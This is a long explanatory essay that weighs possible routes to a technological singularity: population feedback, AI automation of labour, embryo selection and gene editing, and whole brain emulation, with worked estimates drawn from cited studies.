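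Demographers call this shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. Kremer's more general model allows for it. If population growth falls as income rises above a certain level, a long period of rising income will eventually slow population growth. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, soon after von Foerster's paper appeared. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for the possibility that people "might choose to have fewer children". Families came close to the target he had set for the peoplo-stat without anyone building one.

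More than two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate that by 2026 this was probably true of the whole world, which had never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. They project that the world's population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026), whereas the United Nations had expected a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

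Prosperity is the usual explanation for falling birth rates, and the one Gilson (2022) gives in *Baby Bust*. But prosperity can't fully explain it, because Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall was concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. For the feedback loop between population and output, the cause matters less than the fact that extra output no longer produces extra people.

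In his essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (SSC Podcast, 2019), Scott Alexander concluded that the acceleration had ended. The economy and the number of researchers kept growing after 1960, but the economy's growth rate stopped rising.

### Ideas on an emptying planet

Jones modelled the same loop with a shrinking population. In his simplest model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to population, as in Kremer's, while population falls by a fixed percentage, η, every year. If income per person grows at rate g today, it eventually levels off at e^(g/η) times its present level. When both rates are 1%, that is about 2.7 times today's income.

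If population falls by 1% a year forever, all future years of human life add up to about as many as a population of today's size would live in a century. People can therefore do only a finite amount of further thinking. They keep having ideas, but too few people remain for living standards to rise much further. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

The ceiling is lower if ideas also get harder to find. Using estimates from case studies of research, Jones found that income would level off at only 60% to 90% above today's. Knowledge would get halfway to its final level in roughly 85 to 133 years.

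The problem is a shrinking population rather than a small one, because a constant population never stops adding to knowledge. Jones also found that if a society waits too long to adopt the best fertility policy, even that policy may no longer get it out of the trap.

Jones studies permanent population decline as a possibility and does not forecast it. He notes that groups with large families could come to make up more of the population, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose fertility rate has been above seven in recent decades. An MIT summary of a 2026 working paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott also stresses that technology and policy will shape the outcome along with demography. But Jones's result shows that the assumption that ideas come from people does not produce a singularity by itself, since it leads to infinite growth when population responds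 to technology but to stagnation when population shrinks.

### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil argues that evolution, whether biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to create the next, so progress speeds up by its nature, regardless of birth rates. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In a 2001 essay, he predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

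He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but he expects a new one to replace it each time, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so that the overall trend continues. Computing kept getting cheaper through the Depression and two world wars, so he thinks very little could stop the trend. On this view, the singularity would continue a trend that has already lasted billions of years.

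Much of his evidence for a trend this long comes from charts of milestones such as the first cells, the first humans, writing and the computer. The gaps between milestones shrink towards the present, and they form nearly a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales.

Remembering more about recent events than distant ones could produce the same line. Suppose someone lists events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap is a tenth as long as the one before, so the sequence seems to approach a climax today. A scholar in the year 1000 with the same bias could have drawn the same chart with the climax in their own time.

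The biologist PZ Myers accused Kurzweil of choosing milestones arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered with a chart that combined 15 lists by different people. This deals with his own bias, but not with any bias the compilers shared. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose list was among the 15, objected that some of the lists weren't independent. In his 2006 article *The Singularity Myth*, he also argued that an S-curve fit the milestones better than endless acceleration. On his reading, the pace of change was already near its peak at the end of the twentieth century.

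Progress in AI since then has matched Kurzweil's expectations much better than Modis's. That supports Kurzweil's forecasts for computing, but it doesn't establish a law for all technology. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, because no new S-curve followed that of the subsonic jet.

The history of population is a better reason to doubt that any trend makes a singularity inevitable. World population growth had a plausible mechanism and followed its curve for many centuries, then departed from it within a few decades because parents changed their behaviour. A trend in technology would also end if whatever drives it stopped.

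### Could people restart the loop?

Even if population stops growing, the number of researchers can rise for a while. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights Jones's question about how many talented people the world has overlooked in China, in India and among women. It also cites his estimate that temporary changes account for about 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s. These changes include longer schooling and a larger share of workers in research, neither of which can increase forever.

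A larger research workforce could bring substantial gains without causing explosive growth. In one case Jones considers, each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research as the last. If the world permanently had ten times as many researchers, technology would eventually be about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been at the same date. Growth would speed up at first and then slow again.

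Better institutions would have a similar effect. Kremer thought research productivity might rise with income, which would help explain why China and India, poor and populous when he was writing, had produced so little research for their size. Reforms that let more people use their abilities increase the flow of ideas. But that flow would accelerate only if each reform made the next one easier, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

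Cheap energy looks more promising, since coal and steam helped to start the last great acceleration. But if a country spends 8% of its income on energy, making energy free would directly release only that 8%. The larger benefits would come from new uses, such as making fresh water from seawater or growing food indoors. These might make people much richer, but people no longer have more children when they get richer.

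Even if people returned to Malthusian family sizes, hyperbolic growth might not resume. With Kremer's figure of one third for land, doubling technology would support eight times as many people. If the next doubling takes eight times as much research, the two effects cancel and growth is only exponential.

### What if machines could replace labour?

Factories can already turn output into more machines, but machines still need people to work with them. If workers earn 60% of income and the owners of machines earn 40%, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 32% in a standard economic model. Investment therefore has diminishing returns unless technology keeps improving.

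If machines could do all the work, doubling the number of machines would nearly double output, which would pay for twice as many new machines. Economic output would again produce more workers, as it did in Kremer's model, but these workers would be machines, and they wouldn't have to be more intelligent than people.

A numerical example shows how this could restart the acceleration. If land and natural resources account for 10% of production and machines for the rest, doubling the machines raises output by 87%, so without new ideas growth would gradually slow. But the machines also do research. If each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research, doubling the research effort eventually raises technology by 26%. Each doubling of machines then raises output by 135%, so m ≈ 1.2 and growth is hyperbolic.

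In this example, returns to research (r) are only one third. A loop that improves only software, on a fixed stock of computers, needs r above 1 to accelerate. The wider loop can accelerate with much lower returns because it also builds more hardware. It is likely to be slower, though, because its generation time includes building mines, factories and power stations.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for this kind of growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They asked whether AI could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year, which would double the economy about every two and a half years. They thought one of the strongest reasons to expect this was that an AI workforce can expand with investment, which would restore the increasing returns that slow human population growth took away.

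Erdil and Besiroglu also examined nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and jobs that resist automation, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that no one should yet be highly confident of it.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimated that the number of AI systems that could run at a given level of ability was growing 25-fold a year, a factor of 10 from greater efficiency and 2.5 from more computing power. They reason that once AI research effort matches human effort, the total must start to grow at closer to the AI rate.

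They expect an industrial explosion to follow, in which robots build factories that make more robots. The time it takes each new generation of workers to grow up would then no longer limit industrial growth.

The argument is weakest on how long a 25-fold rate can last. Spending on computers can grow much faster than the economy only while it is a small part of the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for growth to slow as it runs into limits such as power supply. They also expect mathematics and software to advance much faster than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

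In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy had already begun to accelerate. In his model, acceleration depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. Suppose the price of computing halves. If firms respond by using three times as much, their spending on it rises by half, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. If they use only one and a half times as much, their spending falls by a quarter, and the slow-growing parts of the economy matter more and more.

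Before a singularity, computing should make up a growing share of all capital, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and productivity growth should be speeding up. Most of his tests of these predictions came out negative, and the few positive ones implied that a singularity was still many decades away.

Nordhaus's data ended before language models were in wide use, so they can't show how easily current AI replaces labour. His tests would also give little warning of runaway growth, because economic statistics show automation only after firms have adopted it widely, and most of the growth in a hyperbolic process comes near the end.

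## Could biologically enhanced people start a singularity?

Civilisation's growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer produced extra people, but extra output might produce cleverer people instead. If researchers found a way to raise human intelligence, some of the children who benefited would become researchers, and they might find better ways to raise it again.

Good's argument carries over to people almost word for word. *SRG 4*, the notes and comments of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, includes a version that begins with an "ultraintelligent person" who far surpasses everyone else at every intellectual activity. Improving people is one of those activities, so this person could produce even better people. One reader replied that a wasp might far surpass all other wasps at everything they do and still be unable to build a simple computer.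 Likewise, a person could be far better than anyone else at improving people and still achieve little, because people have found few ways to make people cleverer. The argument needs a workable method of enhancement, and the one closest to practical use is choosing between embryos.

### How embryo selection works

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and then transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, they can remove a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. Clinics already do this to avoid serious diseases caused by a single gene. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which results from a specific mutation in the HBB gene.

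Thousands of common genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence by a tiny amount. To build a polygenic score, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on cognitive tests, and estimate the average difference in results associated with each variant. An embryo's score is the sum of these estimates for all the variants it carries.

Parents choose among their own embryos, so the score has to predict differences between siblings. That is harder than predicting differences between strangers, because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs within families. Some of a score's predictive power also has nothing to do with biology. If certain variants are more common in families that can afford good schools, they will predict test results without making anyone cleverer, and they won't help parents choose between siblings who would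 go to the same school. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, a 2019 study, found that predictions of IQ and school achievement were on average 60% weaker within families than between them.

Newer scores appear to predict cognitive ability better. Nucleus Genomics, an American startup, tested its latest model on about 40,000 siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health database. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the model explained about 19% of the variation in the siblings' cognitive ability.

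### The gain from one choice

That percentage is enough to estimate what parents would gain. IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 15 points. If a score explains 19% of the variation, and siblings have half the genetic variation of the population, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings is:

15 × √(0.19 / 2) ≈ 4.6 points

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of ten embryos should add about 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 7.1 IQ points compared with choosing at random. Nucleus estimates 7.2. The company also gives 14.3 points, but as Radar Digital explains, this is the expected difference between the highest and lowest of the ten embryos. That figure overstates the benefit of the test, because parents without it would choose at random.

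Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, calculated how much more parents could gain from embryo selection if the prediction were perfect. They assumed that genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, a cautious choice according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016).

| Embryo chosen | Gain with a score that explains 19% | Gain with perfect prediction |
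|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Best of 10 | 7.1 points | 11.5 points |
| Best of 100 | 11.6 points | 18.8 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 15.0 points | 24.3 points |

Choosing the best of a thousand embryos instead of the best of ten only about doubles the gain. The eleventh embryo has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than the first ten, but the thousand-and-first has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all the others, and usually by a smaller margin. For large numbers, the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos.

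Couples rarely have even ten embryos. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the typical number at around five, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using a much weaker genetic score from 2016, he estimated a gain of about three IQ points from ten embryos in theory, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points after allowing for such losses.

The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev also expects less than the companies do. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he used a large study of siblings to set 14% as the most that any score of this kind could explain, which gives a gain of about six IQ points when selecting from ten embryos. Nucleus's 19% is above that limit. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because short cognitive tests are noisy and correcting for the noise raises the percentage that a score explains.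 Using 19% instead of 14% raises the expected gain by only about one IQ point.

Gusev adds that when people retake an IQ test after a month, their scores differ by eight points on average. A family would therefore struggle to notice a gain of six or seven points in one child. Across a whole population, this noise averages out, and a small gain could still have an effect.

There is little evidence from real families. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* used DNA to predict which sibling would be the tallest in 28 families with grown children. The prediction was right in seven families, and in five the child predicted to be tallest was shorter than the family average, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. Nobody has yet followed children selected as embryos to adulthood to measure their IQ. The first baby from an embryo chosen with polygenic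 scores was born in 2020, Gwern reports.

Companies at first offered such scores only for disease. In 2025, Nucleus began to predict IQ from data that parents had obtained through another company. Herasight soon followed with a predictor and said that using it to select embryos would add six to nine IQ points, according to Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. By December 2026, Nucleus was offering to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict their intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. That September, an American advertising watchdog had concluded that Nucleus's evidence did not show that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

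### Many generations in a laboratory

Choosing one embryo from ten, as in the table, would leave most children well within the ordinary human range. To get far beyond it, Shulman and Bostrom considered iterated embryo selection, which repeats the choice many times before anyone is born:

1. Test a set of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and grow the cells into eggs and sperm.
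3. Fertilise eggs from one embryo with sperm from another to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains add up to a large change, then transfer an embryo to the womb.

Assuming perfect prediction and the selection of one embryo in ten each round, they estimated a total gain of less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. Both figures are upper limits because selection reduces the genetic variation left to select from. Once every embryo carries a helpful variant, selecting for it adds no further gain.

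Ten human generations normally take about 250 years. If cells could become mature eggs and sperm within six months, as Shulman and Bostrom suggested, ten rounds would take about five years.

The procedure has drawbacks even in theory. Repeated crossing within a small group leads to inbreeding, so the process needs many donors, which would make the final embryos less closely related to any one of them. Gwern notes that parents could cross the result with their own cells to make the child more closely related to them, but this would undo most of the gain. He guesses that the first embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million.

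The polygenic score would also become less accurate with each round of reproduction. Many variants in the score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with others that do, and reproduction weakens these associations by reshuffling the DNA. Livestock breeders deal with this by measuring new animals and updating their predictions, but researchers couldn't measure the IQ of embryos that never grow up. After ten rounds, they would be relying on data from people whose DNA looked quite different from the embryos'.

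The main obstacle is growing the eggs and sperm, as EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains. Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs they grew from stem cells, but doing this with human cells has proved much harder. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University made eggs from human skin cells and fertilised them. About 9% of these developed for six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Iterated selection would require researchers to make healthy eggs and sperm reliably, many times in a row.

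A less ambitious use might come sooner. With a reliable supply of lab-grown eggs, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos instead of five. Gwern thinks this could raise a trait by one or two standard deviations in practice, or 15 to 30 points for IQ. The upper end is optimistic for IQ alone, since in Shulman and Bostrom's table, selecting from a thousand embryos adds only 24 points even with perfect prediction.

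### Editing genes

Editing could add variants that neither parent has. In *Embryo editing*, Gwern found that the largest single effect in a 2015 study of intelligence was worth about half an IQ point. Further edits would add to the gain. One contributor to the forum discussion *What does LessWrong EA think of human intelligence* estimated that a few hundred edits to one cell could produce someone smarter than any human who has ever lived, if researchers knew which variants to change.

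That condition is hard to meet. A selection score can use a variant that is merely inherited alongside the causal one, but editing that variant does nothing. Each edit can also damage DNA elsewhere, and current methods cannot safely make hundreds of changes to one embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, had tried to change a single gene to protect the children from HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. In 2025, American startups including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced research on editing embryos, which they said was aimed at preventing inherited disease. *How to Make Superbabies* gives a much more hopeful account, in which edited children would be intelligent enough to do Nobel-worthy research and would live decades longer.

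Editing the genes of adults would remove the wait for children to grow up, but it is even harder. An embryo starts as one cell, while an adult brain has tens of billions of neurons, and a treatment would have to reach a large share of them. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting one mutation in the liver, an organ much easier to reach than the brain. Many of the variants that affect intelligence probably also act while the brain is developing, in which case changing them in an adult would be too late.

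### Drugs and the search for something stronger

Drugs act quickly and work on adults, but their effects are small. In a 2020 review of trials in healthy adults, Roberts and colleagues found that modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance on cognitive tests by about 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by about 0.21. On an IQ scale, that would be two or three points, and the gain would last only until the drug wore off. According to the notes in *SRG 4*, several promising drugs seem to have received little further study, so something better may have gone unnoticed, though Bostrom doubted it.

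Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a proponent of enhancement, thinks research should aim much higher. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he sets a goal of creating many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 205. He estimates that only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally. He advises against going further because any change to the process that creates humans brings risks. His survey compares methods ranging from genetics to brain-computer interfaces, but he labels the figures in its comparison table "made-up numbers", so they show his priorities and are not evidence of what the methods can do.

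He has also explained why he doesn't start with a weaker method. According to *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, a key difficulty is finding good reason to think that a method raises general intelligence at all, and a method with that support could probably be made strong. Embryo selection is a counterexample to the second claim, because there are good reasons to think it works a little, but it will remain weak without lab-grown eggs and sperm.

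### How far can the predictions stretch?

Most genetic research on intelligence has used people of European ancestry. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* warns that predictions based on this research may not hold for people of other ancestries. The variants that tend to be inherited together differ between populations, so a good marker in one may be a poor marker in another. Larger and more diverse studies should reduce this problem.

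Selection could also have side effects, because most of the relevant genes affect more than one trait. Gusev cites a genetic correlation of 0.21 between IQ and autism, and 0.06 between IQ and anorexia. He calculates that parents who chose the embryo with the highest predicted educational attainment out of ten would raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4. An ordinary risk of 1 in 100 would become 1.4 in 100, which some parents might accept. After ten rounds of selection, the side effects could be much larger. Gwern points out that variants linked to intelligence mostly go with better health, and parents could use a score that takes several traits into account. But such a score only protects against side effects that someone has thought to measure.

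*Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* notes that researchers measure scores in today's adults, but the same variants may have different effects on children who grow up decades later, because the environment can change.

All these problems get worse at the extremes. Adding up the small effects of genetic variants works well within the range of people who exist, but nobody knows whether it would work for someone with far more of the helpful variants than any living person. The best evidence comes from farm animals. Between 1957 and 2005, breeders more than quadrupled the weight of meat chickens at eight weeks old, which shows that a trait can go far beyond its original range. But many of these birds also have leg problems and weak hearts. Breeders could discard the failures and continue, but it would be unethical to do that with children.

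### Does the loop speed up?

Iterated selection raises scores with each generation, but it is not self-improvement because the embryos contribute nothing to the breeding programme. Wheat yields rise in the same way, because breeders keep working on the wheat. If ten rounds produced people with IQs of 200, ordinary scientists would have done all the work, and the result would be a single, very large increase.

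Biological enhancement can speed up further enhancement only once the enhanced people grow up and improve the method. They could hardly start before the age of 20, and most scientists start later. Suppose the first improvement takes ten years of research, and each improvement doubles the speed at which the next generation can do such research. The research would take ten years, then five, then two and a half, and so on. If there were no other delay, such as waiting for each generation to grow up, infinitely many improvements would fit into 20 years.

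If each generation also needs 20 years to grow up, the rounds take 30, 25, 22.5 and 21.25 years, so only four fit into a century. The time per round can never fall below 20 years, which rules out a finite-time singularity under Ord's theorem on generation times. In the long run, research speed doubles about every 20 years. That is growth of about 3.5% a year, roughly as fast as the world economy grows now. Researchers would still be 16 times as fast after a century, a remarkable change, but the growth would not feel like an explosion to people living through it.

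The example optimistically assumes that every round brings another doubling. The first generation of enhanced people would inherit a method that had already used up much of the available genetic variation. To go further, they would have to find new variants, or design genes that no human has ever had, and test the results on children. Cloning an exceptional scientist might produce another, but Gwern notes that cloning can't exceed the donor, so it isn't what Chalmers calls an extendible method.

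Proponents could reply that a single step might be enough. In his essay *Biointelligence explosion*, David Pearce expects parents to choose genes for their children's future behaviour, which would replace natural selection with deliberate choice and make human evolution much faster than it has ever been. But Pearce himself writes, "Genetic evolution is slow. Progress in artificial intelligence is fast." Even if evolution sped up a hundredfold, it would still be slow compared with the work of a laboratory that can test a new program in an hour.

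The 20-year wait supports Chalmers's suspicion that enhanced brains would be at best the first stage of an explosion. Later stages would need systems that people can redesign without waiting for them to grow up. *SRG 4* summarises a similar view from Bostrom, that most of the routes he lists probably end in machine superintelligence.

An effective treatment for adults would weaken this argument, because researchers could take it and return to work within months. Each cycle of improvement would then take as long as the medical research behind it, which is still slow but has no 20-year minimum. Nothing available today comes close to such a treatment.

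### A few more exceptional researchers

Enhancement could matter much more by speeding up the other routes. A modest rise in average IQ causes a proportionally large increase in the number of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If parents chose the best of ten embryos and their children gained seven points, three to four times as many of those children would exceed 145. If a tenth of all parents did this, which is about the most that Gwern thinks IVF could reach in the United States, the number of people above 145 would rise by 20% to 30%.

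If each doubling of technology takes eight times as much research as the last, as in one of Jones's cases, 30% more research would eventually make technology about 9% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. This assumes that enhanced people do all the research, so the true gain would probably be smaller. Cheaper measures that don't require IVF, such as iodising salt, might do as much. One contributor to *SRG 4* puts the average gain from preventing iodine deficiency at three or four IQ points.

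The case is stronger if a few people make discoveries that larger numbers of ordinary researchers never would. Nobody knows what a thousand people with IQs of 200 could achieve. They might find a quicker route to a singularity that everyone else has missed, or they might decide not to start one. Benson-Tilsen wants such people because he thinks that creating advanced AI safely requires solving philosophical problems that today's population can't solve, at least in the few decades he expects to have. In his view, the best use of extra intelligence would be to make the AI route safer, whether or not that made it faster.

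Either effect depends on how many people use the technology, and there are considerable limits on that. According to Radar Digital, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use, and that selecting for traits such as intelligence lay outside reproductive medicine. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, lists similar warnings from other professional bodies. Nucleus has limited some of its services in Britain and India, where the law forbids certain kinds of embryo selection, according to the encyclopedia article *Nucleus Genomics*. Rules on editing embryos are stricter. A 2020 survey by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

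Public support for embryo screening depends on its purpose. In an American survey, *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, 81% of respondents approved of screening for cancer risk and 76% for schizophrenia, but fewer supported it for traits unrelated to disease. Cost is another objection. D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Laws and attitudes may change, as they did for IVF, but even if they changed in 2030, children conceived afterward would not begin research careers until the 2050s.

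## Could emulated brains or brain implants start one?

An emulated brain would start work as an adult, while a genetically enhanced child needs about 20 years to grow up before helping with the next round of enhancement. Engineers could also run the emulation faster than a living brain and make as many copies as they had computers for.

### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the first detailed roadmap. It has three stages:

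1. Scan. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one under an electron microscope.
2. Reconstruct. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons pass signals to one another, and estimates how each one behaves. People then correct the errors, which is known as proofreading. The resulting wiring diagram is a connectome.
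3. Simulate. A computer calculates how each neuron responds to its inputs from moment to moment, while a simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Emulating a brain would not require understanding how it thinks. A programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing what its chips do, without knowing how any of the games work. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulated brain would likewise behave correctly if it accurately reproduced the brain's parts and the local rules they follow.

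They assume that below some level of detail, the brain's workings no longer matter. If the movements of single molecules regularly changed what people thought, emulation would probably be infeasible. Most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected the right level to be one of the three in this table, and thought it would require scanning at a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

| What the simulation includes | Memory for a human brain | Calculations per second | When a $1 million computer could run it (2008 estimate) |
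|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons and the strength of their connections | 8,000 terabytes | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical currents within each neuron as well | 10,000 terabytes | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 1 million terabytes | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

A few supercomputers already exceed 10¹⁸ calculations a second, though they cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to brain emulation is now a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

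### What the maps and models can do

The first complete connectome, published in 1986, covered a worm with about 300 neurons. The largest today, of a male fruit fly, has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Janelia, an American research campus, has described a draft connectome of a six-day-old zebrafish with about 140,000 neurons. Proofreading the draft will take around 35 person-years.

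In mammals, researchers have mapped only small pieces of the brain. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick cited the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of something it was no use asking for. Princeton University (2025) announced such a map from a mouse, covering about 0.2% of the animal's brain. A similar piece of human brain has also been mapped, but it is roughly a millionth of the whole, and the map's first release included only 104 fully proofread cells.

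The best simulations reproduce some behaviour of small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of more than 127,000 fly neurons whose creators adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model's results matched 91% of 164 experimental tests, mostly on feeding and grooming. But its neurons don't fire unless stimulated, and it can't learn because its connections never change.

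Another team has simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at least 65 times slower than real time. The team estimated the wiring statistically from ordinary brain scans, so the simulation isn't a copy of any person's brain.

A connectome alone doesn't reveal how each neuron behaves, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. For mice and humans, that may remain impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to start with small animals, in which they can measure both wiring and activity, and learn to predict one from the other. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports an estimate that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly are three to eight years away.

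### What would a mouse or a human cost?

Mapping the worm cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. The *At a glance* summary projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human connectome down to roughly $86 billion. These totals are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

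Most of the cost of mapping a brain would come from correcting errors. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Newer AI makes far fewer tracing errors, so the estimate may already be much too high. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a full mouse programme to cost between $100 million and the low billions.

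Scanning a human brain is still a much larger task. Finishing within a decade at current speeds would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

### A better copy is no cleverer

Even if all this works, a more accurate scan doesn't make the emulated person any cleverer. Emulation is therefore not obviously what Chalmers calls an extendible method, though he suggests several ways round the problem.

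The simplest route is to run emulated brains on faster hardware. At a thousand times human speed, an emulated engineer would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. But physical processes wouldn't speed up. Making an advanced chip takes about three months, which would feel like 250 years to the engineer.

Engineers could also run many copies. Training a specialist takes decades, but copying an emulated one would take only as long as copying a file. A million copies of one scientist would share the same blind spots, though. Hall thought science keeps progressing because different people start from different assumptions, so a varied group of originals would probably achieve more.

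The third way is to experiment on the copies. Koene (2011), a neuroscientist who promotes emulation, points out that researchers would have access to every operation in an emulated mind, so they could try small changes and see what happened. They could save the original first and restore it if a change went wrong. At a thousand times human speed, even a change that had to begin in infancy would show its adult effects in about a week. If the copies are conscious, failed changes could cause terrible suffering, and many people would consider such experiments unethical.

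It is uncertain whether tinkering would make anyone much cleverer. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* assumes that an uploaded person could become very powerful through fast, self-modified thinking. But emulation is attractive partly because it requires little understanding of the brain, so engineers who can copy a mind may have little idea what to change. They would have to search by trial and error, as evolution did, though much faster.

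### Hanson's economy of emulated workers

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson asked what would happen if emulations (or "ems") never became much smarter than people. He estimated that their economy would double about every month, which would make it some 4,000 times as large after a year.

He expected growth this fast for two reasons. First, his history of growth modes implied that a third jump as large as the one to farming or the one to industry would cut today's doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Second, factories can already produce machines equivalent to their own within a few months. If workers were programs, factories could produce the computers to run them just as quickly.

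The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Emulation arrives before any other AI that can do most human jobs.
- Running an emulation costs much less than employing a person.
- Engineers can copy minds but can make only small improvements to them.
- Firms are free to copy the most productive workers, and competition drives wages down to little more than the cost of the hardware.

Laws against copying people would therefore slow growth considerably, as would a shortage of energy or raw materials.

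If the assumptions held, ems would bring about a technological singularity through their speed and numbers, though no mind would be much smarter than the cleverest people alive today. Typical ems would think about a thousand times as fast as people, and there might be trillions of them. The model has no finite-time singularity because the doubling time is steady. Hanson expected the period to last only a year or two before something else replaced it, but a typical em would experience that as a thousand years or more.

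The first assumption now looks very doubtful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. I think this is probably right, since AI already does a good deal of paid work while a faithful emulation of a fly is still years away. Most of Hanson's reasoning would still hold with AI systems in place of emulations, however, because it requires workers that are cheap to copy, and both are.

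For now, neuroscientists, microscope builders and AI programs do the work of improving brain emulations. A simulated fly can't help map a mouse brain. Emulations could start improving their own technology once they were able to do research and engineering. They could then design cheaper computers, which would run more emulations, much as Solomonoff imagined for AI researchers. Whether growth then accelerated would depend on the returns to research.

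### Do brain implants beat a keyboard?

Implants would leave the brain in place and add to it. So far, they mostly restore lost abilities. Surgeons have fitted about a million cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve so that deaf people can hear. Other implants let paralysed people control a computer by trying to move.

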